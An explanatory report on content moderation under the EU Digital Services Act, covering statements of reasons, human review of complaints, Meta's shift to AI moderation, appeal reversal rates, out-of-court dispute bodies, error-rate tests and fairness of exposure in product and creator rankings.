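Article 17 requires a platform to give a user a statement of reasons whenever it imposes a restriction because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include removals, suspended accounts, stopped payments and demotion, so a platform must tell a creator if it ranks a video lower for breaking a rule. The platform must state the ground for its decision, the facts it relied on and the ways to challenge the result. It must also disclose any use of automation to find the content or decide what to do about it. Platforms don't have to send a notice for deceptive high-volume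 commercial content, which in practice means spam, or when they have no contact details for the user.

The database's information on automation should show whether a person was involved, but it is often unreliable. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta's transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, yet it made them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Some of these discrepancies may come from different readings of "partially automated" rather than from concealment. Either way, nobody can use the database to count the decisions a person saw.

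Article 20 covers internal complaints and exempts most small companies. Users get at least six months to complain, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can complain too, so a buyer who reported fake headphones can object if the marketplace leaves them on sale. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from relying on automation alone to make them.

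Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a person to review every complaint. Griffin and Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog that it doesn't, because staff can supervise a process without examining each case. They point out that Recital 58, a passage in the DSA's preamble, applies the words "subject to human review" to complaint systems rather than to complaints. They also quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who thinks that even the fraction of decisions that users appeal would overwhelm any practical workforce. EU copyright law offers their reading some support. The 2019 Copyright Directive says that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review", and EU legislators chose looser wording for the DSA three years later.

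The wording of Article 20(6) also counts against them. It applies to "decisions", and the paragraph it refers back to concerns the reasoned decision that each complainant receives. If software rejects a creator's complaint and no employee contributes to that rejection, the decision seems to rest on automated means alone, even if someone checks a sample afterwards, as Griffin and Stallman propose.

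A middle reading fits the text best. One qualified person could decide 5,000 identical complaints about the same blocked link at once, after studying the link and a few of the complaints. If a complaint raises its own facts, such as a journalist's explanation that violent footage came from her reporting, a person would need to consider them. This reading requires more work than Griffin and Stallman's, but far less than a fresh human review of every complaint. Griffin and Stallman come close to it for closed accounts, where they want users to be able to reach a person.

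### Extra review for important accounts

Some users get more human review than others before a platform removes their posts. Under Meta's cross-check programme, when the ordinary process finds that a listed user's post breaks the rules, further reviewers look at it before Meta takes it down. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for an opinion, which the Board published in December 2022.

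There is a reasonable argument for such a programme. Mistakenly removing an election candidate's post the day before a vote does more damage than mistakenly removing a holiday photograph, so a is higher and more cases deserve a second look. The Board accepted that Meta needed some protection against mistakes. Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, and the Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would leave a million errors daily.

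Its objections concerned who received the protection and who was harmed by it. Meta had chosen many of the protected users for business reasons, and it could not show that cross-check led to more accurate decisions. Posts also stayed up for more than five days on average while they waited for review. In 2019, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and users viewed them more than 50 million times before Meta took them down. If a viral post does 90% of its harm in five days, a review on the fifth day can prevent only the remaining 10%. With b = 10 and r = 1, preventing that harm is worth no more than the review costs.

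The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to hide the most harmful posts during the extra review, to separate users who matter for public debate from business partners, and to label some of the protected accounts publicly. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 in full or in part. It refused to label accounts, saying this would make them targets.

Ordinary users have since gained some of the same protection. Meta had already begun to select posts from any account for a second review, based on factors such as topic, expected reach and the chance of a mistake. In January 2025 it said that more removals now needed several reviewers to agree, and that it was using language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can apply a written policy to a post, to assess some content a second time before it acted.

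### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, once the systems consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside companies, according to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*. Those companies employ tens of thousands of moderators for Meta, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). People would still make the critical decisions. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* gives two examples: appeals against closed accounts and referrals to the police.

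*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Its headline refers to staff, but *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relays the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload, for specific content formats, by the end of the year. The shares of workload and staff replaced can differ a lot. If 90 easy posts take 30 seconds each and ten hard ones take ten minutes each, software that handles the easy ones saves less than a third of the reviewers' time. A company that cut 90% of its reviewers on that basis would have no one to decide most of the hard cases.

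In November 2026, some Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation, some of them cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee said that users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at the company.

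Meta rejected the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when acting against violations, and found 10% more actual violations. Both sides could be right, because an average dominated by English spam can improve while decisions about Amharic political satire get worse. The 13% figure is also hard to interpret without the human error rate, since it could mean 8.7% instead of 10%, or 0.87% instead of 1%. To answer its employees, Meta would need to publish error rates by language and type of rule.

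The old arrangement was not good for the moderators. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says critics object when people suffer trauma from reviewing terrible content, and object again when AI takes over and the jobs and accountability disappear. Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work that suits AI better. Sparing people that work is the strongest argument for replacing them, but it does not apply to deciding whether a joke is satire.

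TikTok has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 it put several hundred moderation jobs in the UK at risk as it concentrated the work in fewer places. It said that automated systems already removed more than 85% of the content taken down for breaking its rules.

The loudest complaints about YouTube concern appeals. According to Fandom Pulse's *YouTube Permanently Bans Fantasy Author John A. Douglas*, Douglas said that YouTube closed his channel without a previous strike and rejected his appeal within five minutes. In October 2026, a creator with 190,000 subscribers said that he had lost more than 3,000 videos and his main income after uploading footage from a horror game, and that YouTube rejected his appeals in minutes. Attack of the Fanboy, which reported his story in *Why did a YouTuber lose their channel after a Hellraiser gameplay upload?*, could not verify it, and the story does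 not include YouTube's side.

A fast rejection may still have involved a person. Somebody could watch a flagged two-minute clip and decide within five minutes if the queue was short. But nobody could assess ten years of videos in that time, so either the decision rested on very little of the channel or software did most of the assessment. In November 2025, YouTube denied that faulty automation had caused a wave of disputed terminations and said it had upheld most of them after a second review. It could settle much of the dispute by telling each creator whether a person decided the appeal and which videos that person watched.

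YouTube is also testing a less drastic penalty. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that certain channels facing termination for spam get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos. They can also delete their whole library and keep their subscribers and their right to earn money. The warning period reduces the harm of a mistaken flag, which makes acting without a reviewer easier to defend. But it also shifts the reviewer's work to the creator. A creator who can't tell which of 3,000 videos broke the rule may decide that deleting them all is the only safe choice.

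## What do appeals reveal about wrong decisions?

In the first two years of the DSA, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them. The platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be different, because most people never appeal, and the people who do aren't typical of the rest.

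In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. In most appeals, therefore, a "wrong" decision is one in which the platform misapplied its own rule, whether or not that rule is fair.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common EU template for their transparency reports, which cover the outcomes of complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of those cases, or 39.1%.

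| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

The large social networks other than YouTube and Snapchat reversed between 30% and 46% of appealed decisions. The reversal rate at SHEIN, a clothing marketplace, was nearly ten times YouTube's, and differences in accuracy alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

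### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* treats the reversal rate as the DSA's closest equivalent to an error rate that platforms calculate themselves. But the rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their reviewers never make a mistake on appeal.

The first platform gets 5% of its removals wrong. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, and so does one in fifty users whose posts did break the rules. The reviewers receive 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones, and they reverse 34% of the removals they review.

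The second platform gets 20% of its removals wrong. Its appeal form is hard to find, and only one in ten wrongly removed users appeals, compared with one in twenty users whose removals were correct. This produces 20,000 justified appeals and 40,000 unjustified ones, for a reversal rate of 33%. The second platform makes four times as many mistakes as the first, but its reversal rate is slightly lower.

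Platforms can also discourage appeals. Article 23 of the DSA lets them suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and the company that rejects a complaint also decides whether it was baseless. The largest platforms issued about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube issued 1.52 million of them. A large number of baseless appeals would explain why YouTube reverses so few decisions, but so would reviewers who reject good appeals too readily.

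New evidence also makes the reversal rate harder to interpret. If the headphones seller produces the liquidator's invoice, the marketplace should restore the listing, but its first decision may have been sensible given what it knew. Marketplaces may reverse so many decisions partly because sellers can produce paperwork, though the published figures don't show how often new paperwork leads to a reversal.

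Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let users add explanations or supporting documents to an appeal. That is bad for users whose cases depend on context. But it would also make Meta's reversals better evidence of mistakes, since the second reviewer would have seen the same material as the first.

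A reviewer may also restore a post without believing that the removal was wrong. A marketplace that earns commission on each sale has a reason to give a questionable seller another chance, while buyers bear the risk. Such restorations push the reversal rate above the share of appealed removals that were actually wrong.

When reviewers share the software's misunderstandings, they reverse fewer of its wrong decisions, and the low reversal rate makes the software look more accurate than it is. For example, if the rulebook mistranslates a Slovak word as a slur, the classifier will remove harmless posts and a reviewer using the same rulebook will reject the appeals. A company can also lower the reversal rate by telling its reviewers to grant fewer appeals.

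### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Its reviewers don't work for the platform, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Few people use this out-of-court dispute settlement. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so the headphones seller would need a different one. A user fills in a form free of charge, and the Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope, which excludes hacked accounts and copyright. It then asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Its staff consider human rights and decide whether the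 platform followed its own policies. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year, of which 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to reach a decision. When it looked at the content, it overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193.

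The Centre made another 7,378 decisions without seeing the content. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. Platforms lost 88% of their cases if these default decisions are added to the 1,714, but a default decision doesn't show whether the platform's original decision was wrong. The platform may have correctly closed a fraudster's account and then ignored the Centre's request.

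The same problem probably affects the combined figures for all such bodies. The European Commission reported that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that 85.5% of 7,770 decisions in the second half went against the platform. Defaults may explain part of the increase, because Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these produce most of its default decisions. Platforms may also have become worse, or stronger cases may have reached the outside bodies. The 85.5% figure doesn't separate defaults from decisions on the merits, so it doesn't show how often users win when an outsider examines their case.

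The missing content affects some kinds of dispute much more than others. The last column of the table below shows the range of results the Centre could have found if it had reviewed every case. The lower figure applies if the platform was right in every unreviewed case, and the higher figure applies if it was wrong in all of them.

| Dispute | Cases | Reviewed with the content | Against the platform after review | Possible share against the platform if all were reviewed |
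| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform removed content | About 1,800 | About 600 | 52% | 17% to 84% |
| Platform left content up | About 3,200 | About 2,100 | 63% | 41% to 76% |
| Platform suspended an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 1% to 98% |

Users can supply a link to content that was left up, so the Centre can review more of those disputes. For suspended accounts, the 35% is nearly useless as a guide to the other 4,850 or so. If platforms find it easiest to send the file when the violation is obvious, the true share is higher. TikTok, for example, sent the Centre a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a person's apartment, and the Centre agreed with the suspension.

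### Why platforms send so little

Appeals Centre Europe received the content from Meta in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. It says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were enough. Sometimes they send the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little help. Some also argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the Centre disagrees.

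The platforms have said little publicly. Meta had not commented on the findings when the BBC published its story, which MyJoyOnline republished. TikTok gave no on-the-record statement but pointed to meetings and emails with the Centre. YouTube said it was committed to working with outside bodies and had agreed to share disputed content. The Centre confirms the agreement and says it has received its first material from YouTube, although YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

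Some of the gaps may have a more innocent explanation, which is that the platform had no offending post to send. Platforms gave breaches of their account policies as the reason for most of the suspensions in these disputes. For example, a platform might close an account because it looks fake or because a banned person seems to have opened it. The platform could still send the signals it relied on, but the Centre's procedure is to ask for a piece of content. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies have been discussing common standards for such cases during 2026.

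Some of the suspensions were mistakes by Meta's own standards. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta frequently lifted a ban when the BBC asked about it. Those users had a journalist take up their case, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common such mistakes are. But they do suggest that an ordinary appeal can leave a mistake in place until someone senior at the company looks at it.

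### Mistakes in both directions

People who report content can appeal too, so appeals can reveal missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Which kind of mistake they reveal more often can depend on the type of content. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65 of the 100 removals it examined under rules on restricted goods, but agreed with them in all 19 cases where they had left a post up under the same rules. For hate speech, it disagreed with 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up.

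These results suggest that platforms remove too much content about goods and too little hate speech. But campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech cases. Three of them, digiQ in Slovakia, the 'NEVER AGAIN' Association in Poland and MDI Global in Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 decisions on content left up. The Centre ruled against the platform in 68% of these groups' cases and in about 58% of everyone else's.

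Such groups know the rules and may choose clear violations, partly to build evidence of a wider problem. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around one Champions League match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and disagreed with Meta in every case. That is good evidence that Meta failed to deal with racist abuse after that match, but the comments were too similar to count as 20 independent tests of Instagram's moderation.

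The share can also be low because few complaints of any kind succeed. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, a transparency page from the company that owns Tumblr, lists 161 appeals against decisions on past reports. Automattic treated 159 as invalid, rejected two and approved none. The lack of approvals does not show that the company never leaves up a post it should remove.

Platforms don't always carry out a ruling against them, either. A Czech photographer who blurred the nipples in an artistic nude, as Meta's rules require, got the photograph back on Facebook about three months after submitting a dispute. But the Centre made more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It ruled in one dispute that a video with a faked newsreader's voice broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but the video was still online in mid-April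 2026.

### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides few cases, but its ruling on a post binds Meta. Meta funds the Board, but does so through a trust, which gives the Board's budget some independence from the company.

The Board chooses cases that raise difficult or important questions, like the Pakistani politician's speech about hanging officials. Its reversal rate would therefore be an even worse estimate of how often Meta makes errors than the rate at Appeals Centre Europe. A well-chosen case can still expose a faulty rule that affects millions of posts. The Board can recommend changes to such a rule, as it did with the cross-check programme for important accounts, whereas the Centre decides only the individual dispute. Meta can reject the Board's recommendations.

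The Board has mostly reviewed posts, although in 2021 it examined the suspension of Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a more recent review of account-level enforcement as the Board's first. That review is welcome because the Centre can find out so little about suspensions, but a few cases can't show how many of Meta's account closures are mistaken.

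### What a count of reversals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues, the three Meta employees, argue that appeals can sometimes show that the error rate is above a certain level, but not what the rate is. Their argument is theoretical, and they haven't tested it on any platform's records.

Suppose a platform removes D posts and later reverses R of those removals. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, at least R removals were wrong, no matter how many wronged users didn't appeal. Some reversals won't correct a mistake, because the reviewer was wrong or restored the post out of goodwill. If these make up at most a share e of the reversals, at least (1 − e)R removals were wrong, and the error rate among removals is at least (1 − e)R/D.

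In the paper's example, a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate is at least 4.7%. If a tenth of them didn't, it is still at least 4.23%. The platform can claim to have met its target only if more than about 36.2% of the reversals didn't correct a mistake, since the remaining 63.8% would be about 30,000 wrong removals, or 3% of a million.

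This conclusion holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because R would have been higher if more of the wronged users had appealed. The platform can also know that it has missed the target before the six-month appeal period ends. A little over 30,000 genuine reversals are enough to establish this, and later appeals can't change it.

The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in practice. All the reversals must concern removals in the batch. If the platform removes a post in June and restores it in July, the reversal belongs with the June removals, so using a table of July's reversals would put it in the wrong batch. The platform must also count each removal only once and leave out bulk restorations made after a software fault, unless they concern removals in the same batch and correct the same kind of decision.

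The second reviewer must apply the same rules to the same evidence and be equally strict. The seller's invoice violates this assumption, as does a policy of restoring posts whenever there is doubt. A platform can use e to allow for some of these reversals, but it would need to check a sample of granted appeals to estimate e. The platform must also have set the target in advance for this particular batch, because missing a vague long-term goal in one month proves much less.

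Even when all of this holds, the test can show only that a platform exceeded the error limit, not that it stayed within it. If the platform had reversed 20,000 removals instead of 47,000, the error rate would be at least 2%, but the true rate could be 2% or 20%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting such a result as "no contradiction detected", and they want a platform to say so if too few users could appeal for the test to detect a failure. For instance, if only 2% of the removals were open to appeal, reversals could never exceed a 3% limit.

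The batches also need to be narrow. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, including 10.9 million for spam and only 683,000 for violence and incitement. If a fifth of the violence and incitement removals had been wrong, they would have added less than 0.6 percentage points to the error rate for all removals. Software could therefore mistake political speech for incitement that often while the platform still met an overall error target of 3%.

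A similar argument works for missed violations. Suppose the platform made a million removals, all of them correct, and later removed another 140,000 posts after people reported them and reviewers confirmed that it should have acted the first time. It can't have caught more than 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, so its recall was at most 87.7%, which is too low if it had promised 95%. But the million must include every removal of that type of content, whichever team or program made it, or the calculation will make the platform look worse than it is.

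Agarwal and colleagues first combined this test with an audit. In this version, an auditor examines a random sample, calculates the highest error rate consistent with it, and raises an alarm if the reversals imply a higher one. They found that this alarm doesn't measure quality. If moderation gets worse and the audit is sound, the audit's estimate rises along with the reversals, so the alarm doesn't go off. When it does go off, something is probably wrong with the audit or the records, which is still useful to know.

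### Why the published reports don't allow the test

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to commit to a level of accuracy beforehand, so reversals can't show that a platform fell short of one. The law also doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned through complaints. Complaints could then never disprove the figure, and rejecting more appeals would improve it.

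Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish the number of reversals alongside a target for each type of content, set without reference to appeals. They acknowledge that a company would be tempted to choose a target it couldn't miss, so they would require it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. That would help, but outsiders would need a way to check which target the company really uses. The company also controls how it draws the batches and how strict its appeal reviewers are, and they accept that someone outside the company should make such choices in advance.

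TikTok's reversal rate also depends on which official count of moderation decisions is used. If TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, it made about 7.1 million reversals in the second half of 2025. That equals 2.8% of the 258.69 million moderation actions in its transparency report, or 4.2% of the 169.18 million in the EU database. TikTok has announced no limit for this rate, but if the limit were 3%, it would meet it on the first count and exceed it on the second. Neither percentage is a valid minimum for the share of wrong decisions, because the complaints may concern earlier decisions or other kinds of decision.

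Trujillo and colleagues found such problems at all eight social networks they examined. The platforms' transparency reports and the database differ especially widely on how many actions followed reports of illegal content. Snapchat listed 2,961 such actions in its transparency report but sent the database 1,755,538. X reported 388,095, but the database contains none. Researchers estimating how often platforms mishandle users' reports would therefore have to guess how many reports led to action.

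Records also arrive late. TikTok submitted nothing to the database on 36 days of the half-year. Its typical statement arrived 17.6 days after the decision, and X's arrived 30.9 days after. A researcher matching June's removals with later reversals has to wait for the records and may not know when they are complete.

The template also requires platforms to report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Its country figures are a reasonable substitute for language figures in Poland, but in Belgium they mix Dutch, French and German.

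Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report before publication. Such a check would have caught X listing more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. It couldn't show which of TikTok's two totals is right. A regulator would have to look at TikTok's internal records to find that out.

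## How does a ranking weigh buyers against sellers and creators?

In an appeal, a user asks a platform to undo a decision about one post, listing or account. A ranking contains no such decision, because each listing's place also depends on the scores of the others. If a seller's headphones drop from third place to thirtieth, the marketplace may have left their score unchanged while the scores of 27 other listings rose above it. Moving the headphones back to third would push those 27 listings down a place, and any of their sellers could then make the same complaint.

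A seller can still contest a fact that feeds the ranking. If the marketplace has recorded her delivery time as 12 days instead of 2, an employee can correct it, and her listing will probably rise without anyone judging where it belongs. Most other complaints are about the ranking rule, which people shape by choosing what the software should maximise, how much each signal counts, which experimental results justify a change, and which items get an exception.

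### Targets and weights

One pair of headphones sells to 5% of the shoppers who see it and earns the marketplace €2 in commission per sale. Another sells to 4% and earns €3. A ranking that targets sales puts the first pair higher, while one that targets commission puts the second higher, because it earns 12 cents per viewer instead of 10. A reviewer who examined the results page would find no mistake to correct in either order.

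Companies also sometimes change the weights. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) gives two examples from 2024. Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, began giving eligible US listings priority in search that October. Pinduoduo, a Chinese discount marketplace, reportedly gave discounted products more weight during its midyear sale. Changes like these can raise or lower a seller's ranking even if she has done nothing, and they also change her incentives. When discounts count for more, cutting a price attracts extra visitors as well as persuading existing ones to buy. Sellers can also pay for position. Alibaba's paid-search ranking combines a seller's bid with quality, popularity and customer feedback.

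### The experiments that approve a change

Platforms usually test a new ranking on a random group of users before launching it. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes three such tests at a delivery app, each lasting two or three weeks. The team judged the results by how often users placed an order and how often they ordered from a store for the first time. The second version raised first-time orders by 0.45%. The third reduced advertising revenue by 0.43%, but the team launched it anyway, interpreting the loss as a sign that the advertising software was out of date. An advertising manager might have seen the loss as a reason to wait. Neither of the two order measures shows which restaurants lost orders.

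Tests of this kind can also mislead the people who rely on them. A lodging site with 100 bookings a night might give half of its rooms a more attractive display. If ten bookings shift to those rooms from the others, they get 60 bookings and the others get 40, so the new display seems to raise bookings by 50%. But when every room has it, the total is still 100. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) cites earlier work in which this effect distorted results by a factor of two or more. It proposes assigning both guests and rooms at random, comparing the pairs in which both got the new version with the pairs in which neither did, and using the mixed pairs to correct for bookings that moved between rooms.

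Short tests are also biased in favour of viewers over creators. Kwai, a short-video app with more than 10 million creators, built a system that sends each new video to 200 selected users to give it an initial audience. Kwai mainly measures the system's success for creators by how many are active each day. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), the paper on the system, says that a single experiment can hardly detect a change in that number, because creators become more active only gradually. Viewers' watch time responds much faster. A team that decides after two weeks will therefore see most of the effect on viewers but little of the effect on creators.

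### Usefulness and exposure in one formula

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, pointed out that a recommendation can be fair or unfair to several groups at once. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness*, extended this to people who neither receive the recommendation nor supply the item. For example, when Uber Eats recommends a distant restaurant, a courier has to make a longer trip.

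Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, turned the conflict between searchers and ranked items into a calculation. Let u_i be the relevance of item i, meaning the probability that a searcher wants it, and v_j the attention that position j receives. The platform chooses P_ij, the probability that item i appears in position j. Then:

- the total usefulness to buyers is the sum of u_i × P_ij × v_j over all items and positions;
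- the exposure of item i is the sum of P_ij × v_j over all positions.

The software looks for the probabilities that maximize usefulness while meeting a condition on exposure. Without that condition, sorting the items by relevance is best.

A platform might require each item's exposure to be proportional to its relevance. A single ranking can't achieve this because only one item can come first, so the software draws an order at random for each search, using calculated probabilities. Sellers therefore get their intended shares of exposure only over many searches. Singh and Joachims suggest showing the same person the same order whenever she repeats a search.

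Singh and Joachims show why this matters with a list of six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The example uses a standard formula in which attention falls from 1.00 in first place to 0.63 in second and 0.36 in sixth. If the site sorts by relevance, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men on average (the paper's text gives 30%), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

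An alternative condition is that every producer gets at least a certain number of appearances, and the rest can go to whoever customers like best. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) compare this floor to a minimum wage and leave its level to the platform.

### Two sellers under five standards

Two headphone sellers have relevance scores of 0.52 and 0.48, and the ranking has two positions, with exposure of 1.00 and 0.63. If the better seller always comes first, it gets 1.00 out of 1.63, or 61% of the exposure, though its relevance score is only 0.04 higher. Total usefulness is 0.52 × 1.00 + 0.48 × 0.63 = 0.822.

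The marketplace can give the better seller 52% of the exposure, in proportion to its relevance, by putting it first in about 59% of searches. This lowers usefulness to 0.816, a loss of about 0.7%. The table compares this with other standards, assuming every shopper who notices an item and wants it buys it.

| Standard | Better seller comes first in | Its share of exposure | Its share of sales | Loss of usefulness to buyers |
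| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first | 100% of searches | 61% | 63% | None |
| At least 40% of exposure for each | 94% | 60% | 62% | 0.1% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 59% | 52% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 50% | 52% | 0.9% |
| Equal sales | 41% | 48% | 50% | 1.1% |

Buyers lose little under any of these standards because the two sellers are almost equally good. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.10, buyers would lose about 15% under equal exposure. Proportional exposure would be impossible, since even a seller that always ranks second gets 39% of the exposure, nearly four times its share of the relevance.

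Making exposure proportional to relevance is one of three standards that Singh and Joachims proposed, not one that buyers, sellers or a legislature chose. They say that none of the three is necessarily right for a given application. The second gives each group equal average exposure. The third makes clicks proportional to relevance. For individual sellers, this amounts to equal exposure, because clicks already rise with relevance. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes their approach as resting on the value judgement that items should get the exposure they "deserve" based on relevance.

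Relevance is a questionable measure of what a seller deserves. Software usually estimates it from past behaviour such as clicks, and items that ranked high had more chances to be clicked. The estimate can also reflect buyers' prejudices. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small lead might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women, and a proportional rule would preserve that lead. The rule does stop a tiny difference in score from becoming a large difference in income, and buyers would barely notice what they lose.

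Equal exposure may not produce equal earnings. Once somebody books a host's only room, further views earn the host nothing, while a hotel can keep selling its other rooms. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) therefore proposes judging a ranking by the income it brings providers.

### What exposure guarantees cost

Real recommendations are very unequal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) measured how unevenly a model from the streaming service Deezer recommended music when applied to Spotify playlists. The Gini coefficient was 0.87, where 0 means that every item gets the same share of recommendations and a value close to 1 means that a single item gets almost all of them.

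Patro and colleagues tested their floor on records from Google's local business listings and the music site Last.fm. With 20 ordinary recommendations per user, the less visible half of the local businesses got 32% of the exposure when the software scored them by rating and distance, but only 5% when it predicted users' ratings from past ones. On Last.fm, the less visible half of the artists got 11%.

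FairRec divides the available recommendation places by the number of producers to find the highest minimum exposure it could guarantee each one. The 11,172 users in the local business data have 223,440 places between them, which is 261 for each of the 855 businesses. The program puts 261 copies of each business in a pool. Users then take turns, each receiving the remaining business that suits them best, and never the same one twice. If the pool runs out of businesses a user can still take, the program fills the remaining places with users' favourites. Because users take turns, nobody would prefer another user's list once the best item on that list is removed. Some of the guaranteed exposure comes from popular businesses. Producers lost up to 20% of their exposure on average compared with ordinary recommendations.

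The comparison with a minimum wage is limited, because the floor can be too low to live on. Last.fm had 17,632 artists but only 37,840 places, so the highest possible floor was two listeners per artist.

A more recent test suggests that exposure floors reduce relevance for buyers much more in long lists than in short ones. *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) used Amazon product reviews and film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. The strictest floor barely reduced the average relevance of what users saw when each got one recommendation, but reduced it by 15 to 25% when each got ten. This is probably because many people have several near-equal favourites, any of which can fill a single place. Filling ten places uses up those favourites, and the floor then forces in items they like less.

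Moderate floors, about 30 to 60% of the strictest level, could raise the simulated share of stock sold because popular items no longer sold out so early. They also raised the total value of sales, but Seputis and colleagues warn that this gain came from their assumption that less popular items had higher values. Nobody bought anything in the test, and in the model every place in the list received equal attention. The 15 to 25% loss is therefore good evidence that losses grow with the length of the list, but weaker evidence of how much a real shop would lose.

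A guaranteed minimum audience also applies to every creator, whatever the quality of their work. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with 210 viewers and three creators. The first creator suits 200 viewers, the second suits the other ten, and the third makes poor videos that neither group prefers. If the platform guarantees every creator ten viewers, the second gains nothing, because she already has ten, and the platform has to send ten people to the poor videos. A person would have to decide who qualifies for the guarantee, which brings back the kind of judgement the formula was meant to replace.

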